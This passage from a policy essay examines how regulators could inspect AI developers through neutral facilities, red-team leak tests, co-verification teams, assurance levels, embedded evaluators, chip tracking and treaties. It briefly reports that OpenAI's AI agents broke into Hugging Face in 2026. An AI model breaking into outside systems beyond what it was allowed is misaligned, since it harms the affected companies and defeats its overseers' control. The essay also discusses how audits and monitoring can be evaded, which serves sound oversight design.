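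Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kinds of attempt the teams made. If all 300 attempts targeted the software, the result gives no information about a guard with a camera. If the organiser instead spreads them evenly over the seven paths in the map, each path gets about 43 attempts, which puts the leak rate for that path below about 7 per cent. The regulator should publish those seven figures as well as the total, though none of them covers an attack that nobody thought of.

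The teams might also find nothing because they aren't very good. To check, the organiser can secretly add a security flaw to some copies of the system and count how many of these flaws the teams find. If they find only half, the 1 per cent limit should rise to roughly 2 per cent.

One success in 300 attempts would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent, but that figure would be of little use because the regulator has to fix the leak. The repaired system is a different system, so its count of attempts starts again from zero.

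During real inspections, the hospital could add a few invented patients to its signed list. They wouldn't affect the search, and if their numbers later turned up on a criminal forum, the hospital would know that the list had leaked. This method wouldn't detect a thief who kept the list to himself.

### Publish the failures

A regulator could make the inspector look safe by running 400 attempts to take private data and publishing only the 300 that failed. Each team should therefore enter its attempt in the public log before it begins, with a hash of a short description of its method. Every entry then needs an outcome, even if the team abandoned the attempt.

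When an attempt to leak data succeeds, the regulator should have to disclose at once that it happened, which path leaked and which past inspections used the same equipment. Otherwise, officials could choose which flaws to make public. The regulator can withhold the method until it has fixed the flaw, but for no longer than, say, 90 days. It should also tell the hospital and the developer whether a real inspection could have leaked their data, even if it has no sign that one did.

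A long list of failures may look worse to patients than a short one, although it could come from harder testing. Publishing the number of attempts and the money spent on them makes the comparison fairer.

### Two teams that examine the inspector's machines

Few patients will rebuild a program or read a log, so they need someone to do it for them. Harack and colleagues propose co-verification, in which industry and civil society each have their own experts, so neither has to take the other's word. The industry team protects the developers' secrets, and the civil-society team protects patients and users. Whether this gives the public any protection depends on the details, and one workable version follows.

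All developers above the reporting threshold nominate experts for the industry team. The developer under inspection shouldn't choose alone, because it may want the search to fail. Its competitors want the machines to be sound because they will be inspected with the same ones next year. Patient associations, privacy groups and consumer organisations nominate experts for the other team. A university panel removes anyone who lacks the skills or has a conflict of interest, and a public draw picks five people for each team from those who remain. The regulator has no vote, because its own conduct is under examination. Experts serve a single three-year term, so they can't seek reappointment by being agreeable.

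The levy that funds the facility can also pay both teams, at the same daily rate. Ten people working sixty days each at $1,500 a day would cost $900,000 a year. The money should go through a separate trust that sets the budget for the whole term in advance. Otherwise the regulator could cut the teams' budget in response to a critical report.

Both teams can read all the code, hardware plans, seals, logs and staff rosters. They can choose machines at random and take sample chips apart in their own laboratories. They test the system on mock data and never see the real weights, training text or patient records. During a real check, one member of each team watches the equipment. These limits keep co-verification from adding ten more people who could leak a secret.

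Before the data arrive, either team can stop a check by giving its reasons in writing. Once the search has begun, only events such as a broken seal, a wrong hash or unexpected outgoing traffic justify stopping it. An independent referee rules within three working days and publishes the ruling. A developer could benefit from delay, and the industry team might be tempted to help it, so the developer has to preserve the committed files and an interrupted search never counts as a pass.

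**Publishing dissent.** Each team writes its own conclusion, and the regulator publishes both in full on the day it announces its decision. The regulator can delay publishing a passage that describes an unrepaired flaw for up to 90 days, but the passage's hash goes into the public log immediately so that nobody can soften the wording without being detected.

**Ending an approval.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audit findings that carry explicit conditions and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. An approval of the medical search would therefore list the hash of every program and the serial number of every machine. It would lapse when one of them changed, when someone found a serious flaw, or after twelve months. Applied strictly, this rule would give the regulator a reason to leave known security holes open, because fixing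 them would end the approval. To avoid this, both teams could review just the changed lines within two days, while the facility handles no private data.

The public would learn more from two teams that disagree in detail than from a joint statement of confidence. For example, if the civil-society team approves the software but doubts the guards, a hospital can insist on better guards before it hands over its list.

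### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most proposals for independent auditing try to stop an AI developer from hiring a lenient auditor. But when the auditor is checking that an inspection does not expose private data, the regulator is the one that might prefer a lenient auditor.

The usual advice is for public bodies to do more of the auditing when the material is sensitive. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where risks were severe, checking was expensive and information was sensitive. The paper recommends the same for tests that look inside AI models, and estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The comparison describes how industries arrange their audits but doesn't measure which arrangement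 works best. It is a fairly persuasive reason to let public inspectors examine developers, but a patient who distrusts one government office will get limited reassurance from another.

A pooled fund lets developers pay for audits without choosing the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite. A non-profit with advisers from industry and civil society would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also rotate them after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. The invented developer would contribute $2 million if it bought its $4 billion fleet in one year.

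The fund prevents a company from dismissing an auditor it dislikes, but in a voluntary scheme the companies could all stop contributing. A compulsory levy prevents this. The regulator must not control the money either, so co-verification needs its own trust to hold it.

Licensed verifiers are private organisations that compete for work under government rules. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes it in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license experts to check whether AI products achieve them. Competition is supposed to improve the tests. Fathom concedes that the market hasn't yet developed at scale, partly because industry demand is weak. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

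That essay objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifier, so verifiers could also compete by being lenient. This objection seems right, and it would apply equally to a regulator that hired a firm to certify its own facility. A licence can set a minimum standard, but it doesn't stop a firm from wanting to keep its client. The trust could still hire licensed firms, as long as the regulator didn't pick them.

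AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. The facility's insurer would compensate patients and developers after a leak, and would send its own engineers before setting the premium. This works for thefts that become public but not for secret copies, because patients who never learn of a copy make no claim and the insurer loses nothing by missing it. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that insurance needs clear liability law and that AI risks are harder to insure than local accidents. Insurance would therefore be useful alongside testing but would not replace it well.

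### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage, whose institute AVERI took part in the Gemini tests, and his co-authors divide audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates are their own rough estimates from January 2026:

| Level | Access and time | What it can miss | Independence | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly questions to one system, over weeks | Any deliberate concealment | Declared conflicts of interest | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
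| AAL-2 | Some internal access, documents and interviews, over months | Sophisticated fraud and hidden systems | Accreditation and cooling-off periods | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Full access and monitoring, over years | Tampered monitoring equipment or collusion | Payment from someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, hardware tests and surprise visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several teams, chosen independently | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

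The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

The same scale can be applied to audits of the inspector. An AAL-1 auditor takes the organisation's statements largely at face value, so it could confirm only that the inspector promised not to take data and that suitable rules exist. To show that the inspector did not take data, auditors would need something like the continuous records of AAL-3. To show that the inspector could not have taken data, they would need AAL-4, because that claim must hold even if a well-funded organisation is actively trying to deceive its auditors, and only AAL-4 assumes this.

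AAL-4, the highest level, may not be achievable for a whole AI company today. The medical search is probably the best place to try it first, because it uses only one program and about twenty ordinary servers. Auditors can take some of those servers apart, have rival teams attack the rest and read every line of the program.

Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also examine the co-verification teams, but somebody would then have to oversee the non-profit, and layers of oversight can't be added forever. Public logs and reproducible code help because outsiders who have doubts can repeat part of the work themselves.

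### Capture, missing skills and symbolic seats

An auditor can become too close to the people it examines. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Experts on AI often hold shares in AI companies or hope to work for one later. Some privacy groups depend on government grants, which could make them reluctant to criticize a regulator. Disclosure, single terms and waiting periods before changing sides all help, but they also shrink an already small pool of candidates. If only fifty people in a country understand enclave hardware, a three-year ban on working for developers might leave ten willing to serve.

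Civil-society groups may not have anyone who can read the firmware. The trust can pay for training, laboratory time and specialist subcontractors, and then measure whether the money helped. If the industry team finds eight flaws, the civil-society team finds six, and four are on both lists, they have found ten in total. The civil-society team found half of the industry team's flaws, so it may have found about half of all flaws. That suggests a total of 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, two of them not yet found. If the teams found no flaws in common, many more would probably remain. The estimate is too low when both teams notice the same easy flaws, as they might if their members all trained at the same few companies.

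A regulator can also include civil society groups without giving them any power. For example, it might invite a patients' group to two meetings, show it a presentation and print its logo in the annual report. Written rights to see documents, halt a check and publish a dissent make this harder. The trust should also publish how many requests for access each team made, how many the regulator refused and how long the answers took. These measures don't force officials to listen. A friendlier group may replace one that resigns in protest, so the resignation letter should go into the public log.

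### Judging a claim of non-exposure

A hospital, a journalist or a user who hears that an inspection exposed no private data can ask:

1. Does the regulator claim that the inspector promised not to take data, did not take any, or could not have?
2. Which attackers, hardware faults and dishonest staff does the claim exclude?
3. Is there a public map of all the paths out, including people, disks, fault reports and power?
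4. Has anyone outside the regulator rebuilt the software and matched it to the machines that handled the real data?
5. Did outsiders have time to read that software before it ran?
6. Do several independent organisations hold matching copies of the log's newest hash?
7. How many attempts did outside teams make to extract planted records, on which paths, and how many succeeded?
8. Could those teams find a leak that the organiser had created on purpose?
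9. Who chose and paid the experts, and could either team stop the check?
10. Where are the dissenting opinions and the list of past failures?
11. Has any program or machine changed since the experts approved it?

A regulator that can answer only the first question is offering no more than a promise. Answers to the third, sixth and tenth questions can support a claim that the inspector did not take private data, provided the records are complete. A claim that the inspector could not have taken it requires good answers to all eleven questions, and holds only within the limits given in the second answer.

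## Whether companies, the public and states will accept inspection

Better equipment can resolve some objections to inspection, but others call for changes to the law or to who pays. A patient who believes that no inspector could have copied her file may still object because she fears what a later government will search for, and a developer who trusts the neutral facility may still resent the delay.

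### Developers

An honest developer has good reason to want inspections if its rivals face them too. Safety work is expensive, and a company that does it may fall behind one that skips it. Shavit argues that enforceable rules would let all developers spend more on safety without fearing that a competitor was secretly undercutting them.

Companies object mainly that inspection could expose their secrets. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters story, explains that the two sides kept arguing because a fact that a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be evidence of a model's risks. A neutral facility settles this argument for narrow questions. For example, the regulator can confirm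 that every large run appears in its register without learning the size of any model. The facility helps much less when an evaluator has to explain why a model seems dangerous, since the explanation may contain the secret.

The cost of delay is easier to estimate. If the hypothetical developer's $4 billion fleet lasts four years, it costs about $2.7 million a day, whether or not it is in use. Inspectors should therefore work on committed copies while the fleet keeps running. The law could also set a deadline of, say, thirty days, after which the developer may release its model even if the regulator hasn't finished. The thirty days should start only when the files match their hashes. Otherwise, a developer could use up the time by delivering the wrong files.

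The direct cost looks modest. Suppose the facility, its staff and the outside experts cost $20 million a year, split equally among five developers. Each would pay $4 million, or 0.4 per cent of the hypothetical developer's annual fleet cost. An equal share would be a heavier burden for a smaller company, so the levy should rise with the number of chips a company has.

Unequal treatment is a more serious complaint. A rival just below the reporting threshold has no compliance costs, and a foreign rival may never be inspected. The regulator can apply the same duties to anyone who sells a model in its country, as the EU does, but it can do little about a foreign developer that sells nothing there. It can also publish how many days each inspection took.

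Developers also want to see bad results before the public does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit. A "fail" on the medical search exposes no such hole, so the developer has a weaker case for delaying publication.

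### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for them. Outsiders used to test the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it hoped to do the work itself, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, because a test at the end of development can't observe what happened at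 the start.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing and training. It therefore shows the information to outsiders, who publish evidence and conclusions. An information barrier works on the same principle, but here the filtering is done by people, who remember what they have seen.

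OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
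| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, checkpoints and training data | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many past transcripts |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

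These terms are better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Under the autumn agreements, METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, and Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI refused.

They still fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)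 objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms confirm the point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems to have the balance right. He welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors, whom it admitted voluntarily, but concludes that the company hasn't kept its pledge.

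Independence is also a problem at Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

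Anthropic's exclusion of customer data is the most important term for users, because evaluators can't leak conversations they never receive. But it would also stop evaluators from finding medical records that reached the training data through customers' conversations. The exclusion of model architecture could keep them from confirming an operation count, which depends on the number of weights. Neither company has offered to let a regulator's program run on its secret files in a neutral facility. The pilots show that developers under public pressure will admit a few outsiders they have approved, but accepting an inspector they can't choose would be a much larger concession.

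### Chipmakers and cloud companies

Chipmakers sell to customers in many countries, and cloud companies rent computers to businesses that may compete with each other. Both lose sales if customers suspect the hardware reports on them. The dispute over tracking Nvidia's chips shows how quickly that suspicion can arise, even when the chips would report only their location.

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track chips under the draft: inspections of buildings, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. For the signals, a server at a known place can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200,000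 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the answer arrive early without stealing the chip's signing key.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. The regulator cited American calls for chips to be tracked. Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a hidden control in a chip would help hackers. Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

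A past attack on Nvidia gives Reber's argument some support. Shavit notes that Nvidia once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. In February 2022 hackers broke into the company, stole files that included two code-signing certificates, and demanded that it remove the limit. A mechanism for inspecting the world's AI chips would attract stronger attackers.

The industry also doubted that tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Foster's account is the only evidence of this, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't respond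 to the magazine.

Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more believable. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the company announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors' locations for US government audits. In 2025 Reber had distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software under the user's control, but this software will no longer be optional for those customers.

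Eastland reports that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The chip bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

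A neutral facility could settle part of this dispute. Engineers from several countries could pick chips at random, take some apart, rebuild the tracking software and confirm that it sends only a location. That would show whether today's chip contains a backdoor, but not what next year's software update will do or what an American law may compel Nvidia to add. It also wouldn't help a company holding smuggled chips, because privacy technology protects everything except the agreed answer, which here is the location the company wants to hide.

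Fears of an off switch also have some basis. The bill would only reveal where a chip is. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify that it has a licence before operating. He announced this before Congress had passed the first bill.

Chipmakers might accept an inspection mechanism if it were public, worked the same way in every country and couldn't switch a chip off. Cloud companies have a further worry, because the conversations and files on their machines belong to their customers. They could tell the inspector how many chip-hours each job used, with the customer's name replaced by a code, and let only an approved program process the contents. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* previews a similar system for the company's own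 abuse checks, called "Private Safety Processing". Customers' content would stay on infrastructure the customers control or in storage locked with their own keys. OpenAI's systems would analyse the content without showing it to staff and keep only narrow signals of abuse. The preview suggests that customers with strict privacy requirements can insist on technical safeguards as well as a promise, though it doesn't show that the system works.

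### The public and Apple's photo scanning

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The design had strong privacy protections. The phone would compare fingerprints of the photos with fingerprints of known abuse images, and only images listed by at least two child-protection organisations under different governments would count. Apple couldn't decrypt any match until an account had about thirty, and its staff would then review them. The company put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

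More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop its plan to have phones check for abuse images. They feared that governments would press the company to look for other images too. The software could match photos against a list of protest posters just as it could against a list of abuse images. Apple answered that it would refuse such demands, but governments could pass laws requiring it to comply. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University, who had built a similar system, warned that others could easily repurpose it for surveillance and censorship.

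Within two weeks, researchers had also cast some doubt on Apple's technical assurances by producing different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said that they had used an earlier version of its software and that a second check would catch such cases. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. By the end of August 2023, Apple's director of user privacy was making the critics' argument that scanning for one kind of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

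A neutral facility would have helped with the narrower complaints by letting outsiders examine the list of images, measure the false matches and confirm that the phone sent nothing else. But even a perfect audit would not have answered most of the critics' objections, which were about what a government might order later.

The medical search is easier to defend than Apple's because it runs in a guarded room at a data centre, not on a billion people's phones, and the patients on the list benefit from it. Still, somebody could replace the hospital's list with a list of union members to find out whether their private messages were in the training data. The signed list and the public log would expose the change, and the civil-society experts in co-verification could stop the check, unless a new law took away their power to do so.

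Inspections also tend to widen in scope, even if nobody abuses them. As algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less computing. If the computing required halves every eight months, a rate Bucknall and colleagues cite, it falls to a sixty-fourth in four years. To keep watching for the same capability, a regulator would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 operations to about 1.6 × 10^24, which 512 H100-class chips could complete in about three months. A university could own that many. Shavit excludes personal computers, where enforcement would mean surveillance that he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", and a law could exclude them too.

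Civil-liberties groups might accept the following terms:

- The statute lists the permitted questions, and only the legislature can add one.
- Each new question needs newly published code and a new examination by both teams of outside experts.
- Police, immigration and tax officials can't use the facility or anything found there.
- The powers expire after five years unless the legislature renews them.

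Letting individuals opt out would undermine the inspection. If the search had to skip the data of everyone who objected, a developer could hide the medical records by marking them as objectors' data. Patients and users therefore have to consent through representatives, so the choice of representatives matters.

### What polls show

Most Americans support outside checks on AI but worry about how their data is used. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 81 per cent were concerned about how companies use the data they collect, and 71 per cent said the same of the government.

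Those answers are quite consistent with support for a neutral facility, but no published poll seems to have asked about one directly. Support for "independent experts" could fall once people hear that the experts' program will read their conversations. A useful survey would describe the same inspection to three random groups, telling the first that a government office runs it, the second that a company does, and the third that a jointly overseen facility does. It would then ask everyone whether they expect the government to widen the search later. If the third group objected as much as the other two, regulators should spend less on equipment and more on legal limits.

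### States

A government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres risks revealing its military plans or weaknesses. The standard cautionary example is Iraq, where the United Nations sent inspectors to look for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had stopped cooperating by then, and it let no weapons inspectors back until November 2002. Espionage wasn't the only cause of the breakdown, since Iraq had also lied about its weapons, but other governments can still cite the spying as a reason to refuse inspections.

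States accept intrusive checks when they get the same in return. Shavit points to the START treaties, under which Russia let Americans inspect its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

States that have agreed to inspections may still limit them to protect their sovereignty. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Senate insisted that no sample taken on American soil could go to a foreign laboratory, and Congress later let the president refuse an inspection for national security reasons. A treaty that sent American training records to a facility in a neutral country such as Switzerland would probably meet the same resistance. A treaty that set up a jointly overseen room in each country, with identical equipment, would be easier to ratify, but the host country's police could enter the room on its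 territory.

The United States and China, the most important possible partners, have barely begun to talk. In September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which agree on those two points, though they use different names for the technology. Neither quoted passage mentions inspection. A financier quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

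The two presidents met again in November in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this. It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November exchange took place. On the same trip, President Trump said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

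Even if both governments wanted inspections, neutral facilities would address only some of their fears. A facility can keep a model's weights and a state's test questions secret during a check, but checks there can't reveal an undeclared data centre or reassure a military that considers its number of chips secret.

### Does inspection need the developer's consent?

Shavit's protocol depends on the developer's continuing consent. The developer decides which chips to open to monitoring, though Shavit expects inspectors to use their leverage to add more over time. The developer must also hand over the files behind the chips' logs and deliver the chips that the inspector selects. It can stop at any point, but the inspector will notice, and Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as auditors do.

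A state can stop accepting inspections even after agreeing to them in a treaty. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and six months later it suspended the treaty, leaving the United States with no court to appeal to.

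A domestic developer has less freedom to refuse, because the European Commission can fine it for denying access and can order its model off the market. Whether a fine is enough depends on how much the developer expects to lose from an inspection. Suppose its secrets are worth €10 billion and the maximum fine is €600 million. If a year of inspections carries a 1 per cent chance of losing the secrets, the expected loss is €100 million, and the developer should let the inspector in. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is €1 billion, and paying the fine would be cheaper.

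Companies can also stop offering a product in a country rather than accept inspection. In February 2025, after the British government reportedly issued a secret order for access to encrypted data, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users instead of building a backdoor. An AI developer could likewise withhold a model from a country whose inspectors it distrusted. This risk is greater for small markets than for the EU or the United States.

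At least in a large market, the law can make companies accept inspection without their consent, but it can't make them willing to help. Britain's exercise with Norway showed that inspectors learn little from a host that answers only what they ask, and a resentful company can also answer slowly.

Shavit also draws on arms-control research to claim that the strictest verification can reduce compliance. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping the agreement, but what it reveals can also help an enemy attack. When no level of monitoring satisfies both sides, they make no agreement and keep arming. On this view, demanding full access to a rival's data centres might produce less compliance than demanding a few narrow checks, because the rival would refuse the whole deal.

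The claim is convincing for states, but "strict" can mean either a high chance of catching a cheat or a large amount of exposed information. Coe and Vaynman's argument is about exposed information. Examining more chips, or rerunning more of a training run inside a sealed facility, raises the chance of detection and exposes little more information if the facility is secure. This is why neutral facilities matter to consent. In the example with the fine, a better facility wouldn't change the penalty, but it could move the developer from the 10 per cent case to the 1 per cent case.

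The evidence from 2026 on whether companies will accept inspection is mixed. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access than outsiders had before, so companies will sometimes accept greater demands. But it withheld customer data and model architecture, and OpenAI narrowed what Altman had promised. Public alarm after the Hugging Face break-in pushed both companies towards openness at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how either would respond to stricter demands in a calmer year.

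### Three routes to adoption

| Route | Who can refuse | What refusal costs | Time to start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pilot | The developer, at any time | Reputation | Months | The developer sets the terms |
| Licence condition | Only a developer that gives up the licence | The right to do large training runs, or to buy or operate chips | Probably years, for a new law | It stops at the border, and officials may add conditions |
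| Treaty duty | A state, by staying out or withdrawing | The other side's compliance | Probably many years | Powerful states keep exceptions |

A voluntary pilot is the best way to test whether the equipment works. The invented developer, a hospital and a privacy group could run the medical search on mock data and then on one real data set. The developer should agree beforehand that the others may publish the result, because a company that can withhold a "fail" will volunteer only for tests it expects to pass. Transluce's right to report what OpenAI refused is a good term to copy. Because a cheating developer wouldn't volunteer, a pilot can't show how the system would perform against one.

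A licence condition can make unwilling developers accept inspection. Shavit suggests that a government could make greater access for auditors a condition of approving risky training runs. For the hypothetical developer, a short condition could require it to commit to the training data and job records, admit the two approved programs, and keep the evidence for a fixed period. The statute should set these terms, because an official who can rewrite them can widen the search without asking the legislature. The licence should cover large training runs, not individual chips. Foster's idea of licensing each processor would be easier to enforce, but it would also give the issuing government the off switch that Nvidia's foreign customers fear.

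Only a treaty binds states, and it should come last. Governments will want to see the equipment withstand attacks before they allow it in their own data centres, and a working domestic system would give them something specific to negotiate about. The United States and China could start sooner with an exercise like the one Britain and Norway held. Each would build a small cluster, fill it with invented training records, hide a forbidden run in some of them, and invite the other's engineers to find it. Neither would have to reveal a real model or admit to owning undeclared chips.
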